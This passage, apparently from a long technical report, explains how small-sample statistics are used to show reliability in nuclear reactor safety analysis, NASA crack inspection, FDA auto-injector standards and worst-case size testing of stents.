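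Whether analysts sample the break size or fix it at the worst value changes what the 95 percent refers to. Suppose that breaks in the worst tenth of the size range exceed the temperature limit 40 percent of the time, and that other breaks never do. If analysts sample sizes uniformly, 4 percent of runs exceed the limit. The claim that at least 95 percent stay within it is then true, and the plant has about a 9 percent chance of staying within it in all 59 runs. If they fix the break at one of the bad sizes, the plant has practically no chance of passing. A bound for the worst break also covers all the milder ones, so analysts don't need to know how likely each size is.

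Worst-case values make most sense for conditions that someone chooses. A plant's license sets its operating limits, and the operator can run it near those limits for months. Mendizábal and Pelayo point out that random sampling does not target conditions near the limits, and that checking a pessimistic combination of input values separately takes another full set of runs. It is hard to know which combination is worst, because the value of one input that gives the highest temperature may depend on the other inputs.

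### Errors that every run shares

The 95 percent confidence covers only the uncertainty from random sampling. If the program underestimates temperatures by 200°F, it does so in all 59 runs, and more runs would only estimate the wrong percentile more precisely. In *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis*, Mendizábal Sanz (2024) accounts for this by writing the true value as the program's output plus an error term. In *Statistical Foundation for Decision Making in Nuclear Safety–Related Problems*, Sermer, Hoppe and colleagues (2014) say the usual methods assume that simulated results match those of a real reactor, and they propose an alternative that allows for an imperfect program and imperfect inputs.

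Analysts can include known errors among the sampled inputs, such as a heat-transfer equation that experiments show is off by up to 20 percent. The 1989 guide calls for such comparisons with experiments at different scales, but most test facilities are much smaller than a power reactor and use electrically heated rods in place of nuclear fuel. Applying the results to a full-size plant relies on physics and judgment.

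The input distributions often rest on judgment too. If the temperature follows a normal distribution and analysts assume a standard deviation 25% too small, the value they calculate as the 95th percentile is actually the 89th. When data are scarce, Mendizábal and Pelayo recommend using distributions weighted toward dangerous values or fixing the input at a pessimistic value.

Regulators look for programming mistakes by reading the program. Framatome ANP's *Realistic Large Break LOCA Methodology for Pressurized Water Reactors* (2003) reproduces questions that NRC reviewers sent the company in 2002 after comparing individual lines of code with the manual. In one, they asked why the program multiplied a pipe diameter by 100 when the manual's equation did not, and whether the diameter was in meters or centimeters. Approved programs can also contain mistakes. When Westinghouse submitted its 59-run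 style of analysis, it listed eleven corrections to its previously approved program that could have affected earlier assessments. It checked each one and found the effect insignificant.

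## Crack inspection at NASA: finding 29 flaws out of 29

When NASA qualifies an inspector to look for cracks in spacecraft parts, each trial is an attempt to find a known crack in a piece of metal, whereas in reactor analysis it is a run of a computer program. The trial succeeds if the inspector finds the crack. The test evaluates the inspector and the inspection method together. Methods include X-rays, ultrasound, penetrant inspection (a fluorescent dye seeps into surface cracks), and eddy currents (small electric currents that a crack disturbs).

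### Ninety percent detection at 95 percent confidence

The probability of detection is the chance that an inspector using a given method finds a crack of a given size. Larger cracks are easier to find, so a detection rate means little without a crack size. For parts whose failure could destroy a spacecraft, NASA requires a detection probability of at least 90 percent at 95 percent confidence, which engineers write as "90/95".

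The usual demonstration is a success-run test. The inspector examines 29 specimens with cracks of the target size, mixed with uncracked ones, and must find all 29 cracks. Someone who finds 90 percent of such cracks would pass with probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7 percent. With 28 cracks the probability would be 5.2 percent, just above the 5 percent limit for 95 percent confidence.

Good inspectors often fail the test. One who finds 98 percent of the cracks passes only about 56 percent of the time, and one who finds 95 percent passes 23 percent. An inspector must find 99.8 percent of them to have a 95 percent chance of passing.

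*A Survey of NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022) describes a rule that lets an inspector who misses one crack continue to a larger test and pass by finding 45 out of 46. As with the company that tested more syringes after a failure, this second chance lowers the true confidence, in this case to 92.8 percent. But it raises the chance of passing from 56 to 79 percent for an inspector who finds 98 percent of cracks.

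A part on a crewed spacecraft fails only if it has a crack, the inspector misses the crack, and the crack grows until the part breaks, so missing one crack in ten does not mean that one part in ten will fail. *A Methodology to Evaluate the Feasibility of Descoping Nondestructive Evaluation* (Leser, Parker and colleagues, 2025) expresses the probability of failure as the product of the probabilities of these three events. To keep the third probability low, engineers assume that every part already has a crack as large as inspection might miss, in the worst place, and show that the part would still survive four times its planned service life. The 90 percent detection probability applies only to parts that have a crack, much as the reactor analysts' 95 percent applies only after a pipe has broken.

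The result also depends on test conditions. Koshti, Parker and colleagues (2021) warn in *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* that inspectors have performed worse in the field than in testing. One possible reason is that an inspector with no deadline may examine a test specimen for longer than a flight part.

### False calls

An inspector who reported a crack in every specimen would find all 29 flaws, so the test also includes uncracked specimens to catch this and to estimate how often the inspector reports a crack that does not exist. These false calls lead to needless repairs and good parts being scrapped. Lowering the false-call rate usually means missing more small cracks, and the same trade-off applies to AI software that reads medical scans.

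NASA's demands on false calls are much looser than its demands on detection. Koshti and colleagues noted that the standard required an estimate of the false-call rate but set no maximum. *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2023) recommends a rate of no more than 1 percent at 50 percent confidence, which it translates into at least 60 uncracked specimens with no false calls, though the exact minimum is 69. At 95 percent confidence, 60 clean results only show that the rate is below 4.9 percent, and it would take 299 to show that it is below 1 percent. The looser demand is reasonable if a false call costs money but a missed crack could kill a crew.

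### Fitting a curve and measuring signals

Finding 29 cracks out of 29 does not show how much smaller a crack the inspector could have found. The US Air Force prefers to estimate how the probability of detection changes with crack size. Inspectors examine cracks ranging from sizes they rarely find to sizes they nearly always find, and analysts fit an S-shaped curve of detection probability against size. They find the size at which the curve reaches 90 percent, then take the upper 95 percent confidence bound on that size. The military handbook for these studies recommends 60 cracks if the results are recorded as hits and misses, and 40 if the instrument gives a measured signal.

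A curve of detection probability against crack size lets results at one size inform the estimate at another, but analysts have to assume its shape. In the 1970s, engineers tried to avoid that assumption by counting hits separately within narrow bands of crack size. AFGROW's *Basic Considerations in Quantifying NDI Capability*, part of a handbook on designing structures to tolerate damage, explains that they abandoned the method because it needed very large numbers of cracked specimens. Testing ten bands with 29 cracks each would require 290 cracks.

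Even 29 cracked specimens can be hard to produce, so Koshti and colleagues developed a method that needs as few as 10. It works only for instruments that give a signal that grows with crack size. The inspector measures at least 10 cracks of the target size and takes at least 40 readings from uncracked metal. Analysts then calculate two limits:

- The average signal from the cracks minus 2.36 standard deviations. An alarm threshold at or below this limit gives 90 percent detection at 95 percent confidence.
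- The average reading from uncracked metal plus 2.94 standard deviations. A threshold at or above this limit keeps false calls to 1 percent at 95 percent confidence.

The multipliers are for 10 and 40 readings and shrink as the samples grow. If readings average 10 units for cracks and 2 for uncracked metal, both with a standard deviation of 1, any threshold between about 4.9 and 7.6 meets both requirements. If the lower limit comes out above the upper limit, no threshold meets both and the test fails. The usual remedy is to choose a larger target crack, which the part's design must then tolerate.

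Ten hits out of ten, recorded simply as hits, would support a detection rate of only 74 percent at 95 percent confidence. The measured signals add information, but the method assumes that they, or perhaps their logarithms, follow a normal distribution. Ten readings are too few to test this assumption well, so Koshti and colleagues want engineers to justify it from the physics of the inspection method and from larger data sets.

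### Where the standard flaw sizes came from

Testing every inspector is expensive, so for common inspection methods NASA publishes a table of standard flaw sizes, large enough that most certified inspectors should find cracks that big with 90/95 capability. Inspectors who look only for cracks of these sizes or larger do not have to take the 29-crack test. Most of NASA's crewed spacecraft designs rely on the table.

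The sizes date from the Space Shuttle program. In 1973 C. R. Bishop of Rockwell International, a shuttle contractor, analyzed inspections of 420 fatigue cracks in 164 aluminum specimens, with five to seven inspectors for each method. Bishop wanted to find the crack size that 95 percent of inspectors could detect with 90/95 capability, and first estimated a size for each inspector. He started with the largest cracks and added smaller ones as long as the number of misses still supported 90/95. He took the smallest crack in the group as that inspector's detectable size.

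Grouping cracks of different sizes let the easy ones make up for the hard ones. An inspector who found 28 large cracks and happened to find one small crack would get credit for 90/95 at the small size. One of Bishop's groups included cracks from 0.017 to 0.178 inch deep. For 9 of the 24 inspectors, the data did not support 90/95 even with this grouping, and Bishop extrapolated using a method he did not fully document.

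Bishop reported flaw sizes for both 90 and 95 percent detection without recommending either. He defended 95 percent confidence as the "two-sigma limit" common in quality control, the same rule Fisher had found convenient. Parker and colleagues found no record of why NASA settled on 90 percent detection.

The shuttle's 1974 fracture control plan used these results to set crack sizes for designers. Its standard surface crack was 0.150 inch long and 0.075 inch deep, with an area close to Bishop's figure for penetrant inspection. The plan also included a longer, shallower crack, 0.250 by 0.025 inch, which engineers chose by eye after noticing a cluster of 33 cracks that seven inspectors had found 230 times out of 231. Because the inspectors all examined the same 33 cracks, the effective sample size was much smaller than 231. Parker and colleagues also suspect that the way the specimens were bent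 had opened these cracks unusually wide, so they may not have represented other cracks of the same dimensions.

Many later entries in the table, including those for cracks at edges and holes, appear to come from engineering judgment, and the 2022 survey found no studies behind them.

### A wrong square root and a smaller margin

The survey also found that Bishop had misplaced a decimal when taking a square root in the penetrant calculation, which raised the detectable area from 0.0040 to 0.0096 square inch. A modern analysis of the same data gives 0.0087, so the error more than offset the optimism in Bishop's method. The calculations for the other inspection methods had no such offsetting error. This table shows the share of inspectors expected to reach 90/95 at NASA's standard sizes. Engineers had believed the share was 95 percent in every case.

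| Method | Short, deep crack | Long, shallow crack |
|---|---|---|
| Penetrant | 95% | 51% |
| Ultrasound | 42% | 45% |
| Eddy current | 85% | 17% |

The figure is 50 percent for X-rays, where the standard size is a crack through 70 percent of the metal's thickness. It could be lower in practice, because both contractors had chemically etched all the specimens, which makes cracks easier to see on X-rays, and NASA does not require etching before an X-ray inspection.

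These percentages are rough. The eddy-current figures rest on only four inspectors, and ultrasonic and eddy-current equipment has improved since 1973. But the modern analysis left out the weakest penetrant inspector and the weakest eddy-current inspector because they had too much influence on the result. Including the penetrant inspector would more than triple the average detectable area, from 0.0042 to 0.0139 square inch. Leaving out the weakest people is a questionable way to estimate what nearly all inspectors can do, although extreme results can also come from recording errors.

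William Prosser, who led the work, said in NASA's *NDE Survey Examines the Origin of Detectable Flaw Sizes Used in Spacecraft* (2022) that the detectable flaw sizes were still somewhat conservative, but "not as high as we originally thought". NASA knows of no failure in some fifty years that it could attribute to them. That record is reassuring about spacecraft as a whole but is weak evidence that the inspectors are good at finding cracks. A failure would need a large enough crack in a bad place, an inspector who missed it, and growth fast enough to use up the fourfold margin on service life. If such cracks are very rare, we would expect no failures even with poor inspectors.

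Parker and colleagues wrote a new rule for the next revision of the standard, which NASA published in 2023. Under the rule, a study that sets a standard flaw size must use at least 10 inspectors who represent the people doing the work, and 90 percent of inspectors must be expected to find flaws of that size with 90/95 capability.

### Estimating the risk of dropping an inspection

After its inspections had found few flaws, SpaceX asked NASA why it should keep looking for cracks, arguing that the inspections added cost but no reliability. Leser and colleagues disagreed. Dropping an inspection that catches 90 percent of dangerous cracks makes failure from such cracks ten times as likely, and dropping one that catches 99 percent makes it a hundred times as likely. Whether the increase matters depends on how often such cracks occur, which past inspections can help estimate.

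SpaceX gave the NASA team access to five years of eddy-current inspections of bolt holes. The first search returned 54,807 records with a rejection rate above 2 percent. The team removed duplicates, abandoned forms and holes of the wrong type, and dropped the first two years because reporting was not yet standardized. That left 33,630 inspections on three parts, with 85 initial rejections. Technicians had smoothed the rejected holes and inspected them again, and only five failed. The team added a sixth because smoothing had removed too much metal to tell whether the hole had been cracked.

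Six cracks found in 33,630 holes give a 95 percent upper bound of about 0.04 percent on the chance that a hole has a detectable crack. NASA's *NESC Develops Method for Estimating Risk When Reducing NDE* presented this result to a wider audience in 2026. The method treats every detectable crack as one that would break the part, because the records did not include crack sizes, and this probably overstates the risk.

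The bound depends heavily on what counts as a crack. If all 85 initial rejections counted, it would be about 0.30 percent. The bound is also per hole, and each part had on the order of 100 holes. If holes were independent and each had a 0.04 percent chance of a detectable crack, about 4 percent of parts would have at least one.

All six cracks were found on the same part, which accounted for 12,118 of the inspections. The bound for that part alone is about 0.10 percent. If every hole on all three parts had the same independent chance of a crack, the chance of finding all six on one part would be less than 1 percent. Leser and colleagues call such a pattern a possible warning but say it is hard to tell whether pooling the parts was wrong. The low probability suggests that either the parts differed or the cracks came in clusters. The pooled bound does not account for either possibility.

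NASA assumes, but has not demonstrated, that a part meeting its full requirements has less than a 1 in a million chance of failing. Supporting that figure from records alone would take 3 million inspections with no flaws found. Leser and colleagues therefore expect that dropping an inspection will always mean accepting more risk, and they recommend at least 5,000 past inspections before anyone considers it. With one flaw found in 5,000 inspections, the upper bound is 0.095 percent, just under the 0.1 percent limit for the second-lowest of NASA's five risk levels.

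The estimate also applies to future parts only under certain conditions. The method covers one type of inspection on parts machined from wrought metal, and excludes welds, castings, forgings and 3D-printed parts, which vary more. Engineers must justify pooling different parts, and any change to the manufacturing process invalidates the old records. The records must also include parts the manufacturer scrapped after a production fault. Even then, dropping the inspection removes one way to notice that the process has changed, so Leser and colleagues recommend that NASA consider requiring another form of monitoring in its place.

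## Emergency auto-injectors: reliability set by harm and shown by measurement

Like NASA, makers of emergency auto-injectors need to show that failures are too rare to measure by counting them. An auto-injector is a spring-loaded syringe that pushes out its needle and delivers a fixed dose when the user triggers it. People with severe allergies carry one filled with epinephrine (adrenaline) in case of anaphylaxis, an allergic reaction that can kill within minutes. Each injector works only once, so nobody can test it beforehand, and the patient may not have a second one. The FDA therefore recommends a failure rate of no more than 1 in 100,000.

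### Matching reliability to harm

Device companies often choose a reliability target from an internal table, according to the harm a failure could cause. A typical table might require 90 percent reliability if a failure would only annoy the user, 95 percent if it could cause a minor injury, and 99 percent or more if it could cause a serious one, all at 95 percent confidence. Some companies accept lower confidence for the mildest harms.

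The severity ratings come from a risk analysis under ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. The company lists the ways its device could hurt someone, estimates how severe and how likely each harm is, and compares the results with its own criteria for acceptable risk. ISO 14971 doesn't specify a reliability, confidence level or sample size for each level of severity, so "95/95 per ISO 14971" in a test protocol refers to a company decision.

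ISPE, a society of pharmaceutical engineers, notes that the reliability a product needs depends on whether the patient could get other treatment in time, as well as on the severity of the harm. A patient whose weekly arthritis injector jams can use another one the next day, but someone in anaphylaxis may not have time to get a replacement.

In November 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a table for one kind of product. ISO's *Specification and demonstration of system reliability of single-use drug delivery systems* (2025) defines five reliability levels according to what could happen if the patient does not get the drug. It considers existing injector standards sufficient for the lowest three. The top two have these minimums:

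| Harm if the device does not deliver the drug | Each primary function | Whole device |
|---|---|---|
| Death or permanent impairment | 99.99% | 99.999% |
| Injury that would become permanent without medical treatment | 99.0% | 99.9% |

A primary function is a task such as delivering an accurate dose. The requirement for the whole device is stricter because, as ISO explains, a slightly inaccurate dose may still help the patient, while failing to deliver any dose cannot. The top level allows one-hundredth as many failures as the level below, so a company's target can change a hundredfold depending on whether it assumes that an untreated patient would die or would reach a hospital in time.

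### How the FDA settled on 1 in 100,000

FDA's draft guidance *Technical Considerations for Demonstrating Reliability of Emergency-Use Injectors* (2020) recommends 99.999 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence for injectors used in emergencies such as anaphylaxis, opioid overdose, poisoning and severe low blood sugar.

The FDA chose a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 after rejecting a higher and a lower rate, using example probability ranges from ISO 14971. On that scale, events that happen about 1 time in 10,000 are "probable". The FDA judged from experience that emergency injectors failing this often would probably cause an unacceptable rate of adverse events and might have to be recalled. Events rarer than 1 in 1,000,000 are "improbable", but the agency thought that requiring this with current technology could cause drug shortages or delay new products. The chosen rate is at the upper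 end of the "remote" range, and the FDA noted that recent applications had shown it was achievable.

The target is strict because of the harm a failure can cause, but feasibility also had a large part in setting the number. The FDA did not estimate how many patients would die at each failure rate. Its concern about shortages is still reasonable, because a stricter rule that left even 1 patient in 1,000 without an injector would leave ten times as many people untreated as a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

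The FDA also applied the scale cautiously. It used the ranges for failures to inject, although ISO 14971 is concerned with the probability of harm. Some of those failures do no lasting harm, because the patient has a second injector or an ambulance arrives in time. The agency will also consider other targets in some cases, such as counterterrorism products or unmet medical needs.

The draft guidance is still marked "Not for implementation" on the FDA's website, but it already affects manufacturers. Motruk and Blazei (2021), in *Understanding Your Process Reliability*, report that the FDA had asked some companies to show 99.999 percent reliability, including for injectors already on the market. Some companies had to reverse-engineer their products to improve them, which caused shortages of critical treatments. The FDA had chosen a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 partly to avoid shortages. *Industry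 Perspective* (2025), a presentation by the drug-delivery company Kindeva, still gives 99.999 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence as the FDA's recommendation.

The FDA gave no reliability figure in its newer and broader draft, FDA's *Essential Drug Delivery Performance Characteristics* (2026), published in October 2026. Manufacturers should base their sampling plans on risk, including whether the product is for emergencies or long-term treatment, and justify how many production lots they test. For a typical auto-injector, the characteristics to verify include:

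- dose accuracy
- how far the needle extends
- the force needed to remove the cap and to trigger the injection
- injection time
- the click or visual signal that tells the user the injection is complete

The list leaves out component details such as the needle's inner diameter, because their effect already shows up in the injection time. The FDA also expects makers of emergency products to put them through the stresses of shipping, storage and use, in the order they would occur, before testing.

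### Measuring instead of counting

The success-run formula requires 299,572 injectors with no failures to show 99.999 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence. ISO notes that such numbers can be prohibitive. At the $200 per unit that Eubanks assumed for a home-use injector, the units alone would cost about $60 million. Even an injector that fails once in a million uses would have about a one-in-four chance of failing the test. According to Motruk and Blazei, manufacturers used to aim for 99.9 percent reliability, partly because pass/fail testing is practical at that level.

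Manufacturers can use far fewer units if they measure a characteristic, such as the force needed to trigger the injector, and calculate a tolerance interval, as aircraft designers do for the strength of materials. For measurements that follow a normal distribution, its limits are

x̄ ± k × s

where x̄ is the sample average, s is the sample standard deviation and k is a multiplier from a table or statistical software. The multiplier grows with the reliability claimed and shrinks with a larger sample. If only an upper or only a lower limit matters, k for 95/95 is about 2.91 with 10 units and 2.22 with 30. These are the one-sided values at 95 percent confidence:

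| Units measured | 95% reliability | 99.99% | 99.999% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 6.2 | 7.1 |
| 30 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | 1.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

Suppose an injector must trigger at no more than 30 newtons (about the weight of 3 kilograms). The company measures the activation force of ten injectors and gets 21.0, 22.4, 20.1, 23.2, 21.8, 22.9, 20.7, 21.5, 22.1 and 24.3 newtons. The average is 22.0 and the standard deviation is 1.26. The 95/95 upper limit is

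22.0 + 2.91 × 1.26 = 25.7 newtons

This limit is below 30 newtons, so the company can claim with 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of its injectors meet the requirement. For 99.999 percent, the multiplier is 7.1 and the limit is about 31 newtons, so the ten injectors do not support the claim. If the company had measured 30 injectors and found the same average and standard deviation, the limit would be 28.9 newtons and the claim would hold. Supporting the same claim with pass/fail trials would take 299,572 of them.

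Some characteristics can be wrong in either direction. A needle that extends too little may not reach muscle, and one that extends too far may hit bone. Motruk and Blazei describe an injector whose needle must extend between 17.0 and 20.0 mm. The tolerance interval for 99.99 percent of units at 95 percent confidence is 17.6 to 19.4 mm, which lies inside the specification, so the injector passes. Two-sided intervals need somewhat larger multipliers because they must cover both tails.

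### What the measurements assume

As with aircraft materials, the weak point is the assumed shape of the tail. A normal distribution puts 1 value in 100,000 more than about 4.26 standard deviations above the average. In a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which looks similar near the center but has heavier tails, about 1 value in 740 lies that far above the average. A sample of 30 from that distribution would often pass a standard check for normality, and the company could then claim a failure rate less than a hundredth of the true one.

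A manufacturing defect may not appear in the tail of the measurements. Suppose 1 injector in 10,000 contains a deformed part and will not fire, while the rest trigger at close to 22 newtons. A sample of 30 has a 99.7 percent chance of containing no deformed part, and its measurements would look excellent even though the true failure rate would be at least ten times the FDA's limit. Tolerance intervals describe the ordinary variation among properly made injectors, so a company has to control defects by other means, such as inspecting parts and investigating every failure.

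Companies can also go wrong by pooling measurements from different sources. Plastic parts are often made in several molds, and Motruk and Blazei point out that parts often differ more between molds than within one. Suppose three molds make parts with average lengths of 49.8, 50.0 and 50.2 mm, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm, and the specification is 49.2 to 50.8 mm. With 30 parts from each mold, a 99.99 percent tolerance interval extends at most 0.51 mm either side of a mold's average, so every mold passes. If the company pools all 90 parts, the standard deviation nearly doubles to 0.19 mm, and the interval runs from 49.14 to 50.86 mm, which is outside the specification.

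The pooled calculation is wrong because it treats three narrow distributions as one wide normal distribution. Analyzing each mold separately fixes that, but the company should decide to do so before it sees the results. Otherwise it could keep splitting the data until every group passed. It also has to test each new mold, since results from the first three would be weak evidence about a fourth.

Sampling from too few sources causes the opposite error. If all 30 injectors come from one lot, the standard deviation leaves out any variation between lots, and the limits are too narrow. The FDA wants manufacturers to justify the number of lots, which helps guard against this error. According to Motruk and Blazei, pooling years of production is not a good answer either, because it can widen the interval until it no longer represents the product.

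### Combining the parts in a fault tree

An injector with an acceptable activation force can still fail, because the needle may be blocked or the spring too weak to push out the whole dose. The FDA recommends a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure to inject through its possible causes down to basic events, such as a weak spring, whose probabilities engineers can estimate. The FDA also counts an injector that goes off too early as a failure, since the patient then has no dose left.

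Two kinds of connection, called gates, combine the probabilities. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough for failure, so small probabilities roughly add. If the trigger jams in 2 injectors per million, the needle is blocked in 4 and the spring is too weak in 3, about 9 per million fail, just under the FDA's limit of 10. At an AND gate, failure requires every cause to occur, so the probabilities multiply if the events are independent. In Motruk and Blazei's example of automated inspection, a defective part reaches a patient only if the factory makes one and the inspection system misses it. If 1 spring in 1,000 is defective and the system misses 1 defective spring in 1,000, about 1 injector in a million has a defective spring.

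The company needs evidence for both figures. To show by pass/fail testing, at 95 percent confidence, that the system misses no more than 1 defective spring in 1,000, the company would have to run 2,995 defective springs through the system without a miss. NASA's inspectors had to find only 29 cracks, because they needed to show only 90 percent detection.

The multiplication also fails if the two events share a cause. The FDA tells manufacturers to consider such common-cause failures and to check whether they can justify assuming independence. Suppose a worn tool gives 1 percent of the defective springs a flaw that the inspection system cannot detect. The rate of defective springs reaching patients rises from 1 to about 11 per million, so this branch of the tree alone exceeds the limit for the whole injector. A test of the inspection system would reveal the problem only if it included springs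 with that flaw.

The target for individual functions is also hard to reconcile with the target for the whole injector. According to Motruk and Blazei, the FDA accepts 99.99 percent reliability in most applications for each of four functions: activation force, extended needle length, delivered volume and delivery time. If 1 injector in 10,000 were outside its limits on each function, and no injector were outside its limits on more than one, 4 in 10,000 would be out of specification. That is 40 times the failure rate allowed by the FDA's recommendation for the whole device.

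The two targets are consistent only if nearly all out-of-specification injectors still deliver the drug. That may be true when the limits are cautious, since a needle 0.1 mm too long probably still works. But the FDA says limits should reflect clinical performance, not what the factory can achieve. The closer a limit is to the point where patients are harmed, the less sense it makes to accept 99.99 percent for that function. A company therefore needs evidence of how far an injector can be outside its limits and still work.

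It also has to combine the confidence levels. If ten branches each have an independent bound at 95 percent confidence, all ten bounds hold at once only about 60 percent of the time. The sum of the bounds may still be conservative, because most of them are higher than the true rates, but its confidence is not automatically 95 percent. The FDA asks for a cumulative analysis without explaining how to combine the confidence levels.

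A fault tree can only include failures that someone has thought of, so the FDA expects companies to update it when testing or use reveals a new one. Both the FDA and ISO leave out mistakes by users, which companies study separately. These mistakes can be far more common than mechanical failures. *Evaluation of a novel autoinjector for subcutaneous self-administration of belimumab* describes a trial in which lupus patients attempted 736 injections, 16 of which failed. The investigators attributed 14 of the failures to use errors. That is about 1 injection in 50 among people who used the device every week, and someone using an injector for the first time during an allergic reaction could easily do worse. In practice, an injector with 99.999 percent reliability may deliver its drug much less often than that.

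### What the EpiPen complaints can show

The EpiPen, the best-known epinephrine auto-injector, shows how hard it is to check such a claim after a product is on sale. Meridian Medical Technologies, then part of Pfizer, made it for another company, Mylan. FDA inspected Meridian's factory in early 2017, and its findings led to a warning letter, *Meridian Medical Technologies, Inc. a Pfizer Company* (2017).

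In February 2016 Meridian tested a delivery of the component that fires the injector and found a unit that did not work. It rejected that lot and a related one, but kept using other lots while the supplier investigated. In April it received a complaint about an EpiPen that had failed to activate, opened the device, and found the same type of defect, a deformed part. In June it decided the defect was infrequent and closed the case without examining all its reserve samples from the lot.

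Between 2014 and 2017, Meridian received 171 injectors that had reportedly failed to activate even though patients had used them correctly. It did not open most of them, although its quality lead told inspectors that opening them was the only way to detect the defect. The FDA wrote that the company had received hundreds of complaints of EpiPens failing in life-threatening emergencies, and that some of the patients later died. Pfizer told Fox Business that it had no information indicating that product problems had caused any deaths.

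Meridian recalled 13 US lots distributed between December 2015 and July 1, 2016. Mylan said in a statement quoted by Managed Healthcare Executive that the recall followed two reports from outside the United States that injectors had failed to activate. The FDA described the number of reported failures as small but supported the recall because an untreated allergic reaction can be fatal.

The FDA also criticized how Meridian had verified the design. The company had taken its sample sizes from the civilian version of the military's lot-inspection standard, which is meant to pass good lots reliably but does not ensure that bad ones fail. One plan in that standard, for an acceptable defect rate of 0.65 percent, tests 20 units and allows no failures. An injector that failed 5 percent of the time would pass that plan 36 percent of the time.

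Pfizer said it had shipped more than 30 million EpiPens worldwide since 2015, but not how many of them people had fired. Most emergency injectors expire unused, and an injector that nobody fires cannot generate a complaint about failing to activate, so the failure rate should be based on the number fired. Dividing the 171 complaints by the 30 million shipped gives about 0.6 per 100,000, which seems to meet the FDA's later target. But unless people fired at least 17.1 million, or 57 percent, the rate was above 1 in 100,000. If they fired 1 in 20, it was about 11 in 100,000. The complaint count also starts a year earlier than the shipment count.

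The count of 171 could be too high or too low. It may include patients who made a mistake without realizing it. In the lupus trial, patients reported two device malfunctions and the investigators confirmed only one. The count may also leave out people whose injectors failed but who never complained or sent the device back, especially during an emergency. These errors are probably much larger than the effect of chance, which alone would put the 95 percent upper bound at about 194.

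Trials give a clearer count of injections but include too few of them. *The Reliability of Auto-Injectors in Clinical Use* (Dostal, Taubel and colleagues, 2023) reports 12 malfunctions in about 3,000 injections across ten studies, or 0.4 percent. The 12 include both malfunctions from the lupus trial. Most of the devices were for long-term treatment, so this rate does not show that emergency injectors miss the FDA's target. Even zero malfunctions in 3,000 injections would show only that the rate was below 0.1 percent, which is a hundred times the FDA's limit.

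Complaints are more useful for finding out what goes wrong. Meridian identified a trend only when it received a set number of similar complaints about a single lot, and it had no statistical reason for that number. A defective component can end up in many lots. If the threshold were three, Meridian could receive two complaints about the same failure from each of 13 lots, 26 in all, without identifying a trend. The FDA told the company to compare complaints across lots as well as within them.

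Meridian would probably have learned more by opening the returned injectors than by testing random ones. If 1 injector in 1,000 had the deformed part, a hundred times the FDA's limit, there would be a 74 percent chance that none of 300 randomly chosen reserve samples had it. Injectors that have already failed to activate are much more likely to contain the deformed part.

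## Stents and other device families: testing only the worst sizes

An emergency injector comes in two or three doses, but a stent can come in dozens of sizes. A stent is a small mesh tube, usually metal, that holds a narrowed artery open. A doctor threads it into place on a catheter (a long, thin tube), and in many designs a balloon then expands it. Because arteries vary, a company might sell one design in 40 combinations of diameter and length. Testing 59 of each size would take 2,360 stents for a single requirement, and FDA's *Non-Clinical Engineering Tests and Recommended Labeling for Intravascular Stents* (2010) covers about 30 kinds of test. Testing only the four most extreme sizes would take 236, and testing only the size most likely to fail would take 59.

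Testing fewer sizes saves companies money on stents and also makes a reliable family more likely to pass. If every size were 99.9 percent reliable, the family would have only about a 9 percent chance of getting through 2,360 trials without a failure, compared with 79 percent for 236 trials and 94 percent for 59.

### Choosing the worst case

The size or variant most likely to fail is the worst-case configuration. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Design Verification Device Size and Sample Size Selection* (2015), known as F3172, gives makers of devices for use inside blood vessels a way to find it. (ASTM is an organization that publishes technical standards.) Engineers work through three steps for each requirement:

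1. List the features that affect whether the device meets the requirement. For the pull strength of a catheter, these are the shaft's material, its cross-section and the way its parts are bonded.
2. Group the sizes that share those features.
3. Test every group, only the worst group, or a selection of groups.

ASTM's main example is a balloon catheter with five balloon diameters and five lengths, which makes 25 sizes. The connector at the end is identical on all of them, so the company can test it on any size. If the family uses two shaft designs, the pull test needs one size from each. The relationship between pressure and balloon diameter differs for each of the five diameters, so testing it requires five sizes, one of each diameter. Deflation takes longer when the balloon holds more fluid, so the company tests deflation with the largest balloon on each shaft design.

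ASTM accepts worst-case testing when engineers understand how a device's features affect its performance, from past data or from analysis and simulation. If they don't know which size is worst, they can test the largest and smallest diameters, each at the longest and shortest lengths (the "four corners"). They should choose the sizes before testing and justify leaving any out.

For stents, the choice of which size to test often depends on a simulation of fatigue, the cracking of metal under many small repeated loads. An artery widens and narrows with each heartbeat, and ten years at 72 beats a minute is about 380 million cycles. Engineers divide a computer model of the stent into small elements, calculate the strain in each, and compare the highest strains with what the metal can withstand, which gives a safety factor for each size. If three diameters had safety factors of 1.8, 1.5 and 1.3,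 the company would test the one with 1.3.

ASTM warns that the size with the lowest calculated margin might not be the weakest once manufactured. Manufacturing can vary between sizes, for example if polishing removes scratches less thoroughly from long stents than from short ones. A device with several components can also fail at a joint that the engineers did not model.

### What the 59 units show

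Suppose a company tests 59 stents of its worst size and none fails. The 95/95 claim covers only that size. To extend it to the other 39 sizes, the company needs an engineering argument that each is at least as reliable. Reactor analysts rely on the same kind of argument when they analyze only the worst pipe break, and so would anyone who tested a language model only on the prompts they thought hardest.

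If the argument is right, the claim covers all 40 sizes with no loss of confidence. If it is wrong, the 59 results don't measure the reliability of the size that is actually worst. That size could be 80 percent reliable and the test would be just as likely to pass. The 5 percent risk of a false claim doesn't include the risk that the engineers picked the wrong size, which the company can't estimate from the test results.

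Testing all four corner sizes extends the statistical claim to each of them. The family passes only if all four sizes pass, so a family with any corner size below 95 percent reliability still has less than a 5 percent chance of passing. But the company has to assume that none of the 36 sizes in between is less reliable than the corners.

Another option is to draw the 59 stents at random from all 40 sizes. But average reliability can be high even when one size is bad, just as it can when one production line is bad. If the sizes were equally common and one of them always failed, the sample would have a 22 percent chance of containing no stents of that size. ASTM suggests combining only sizes that share the important features.

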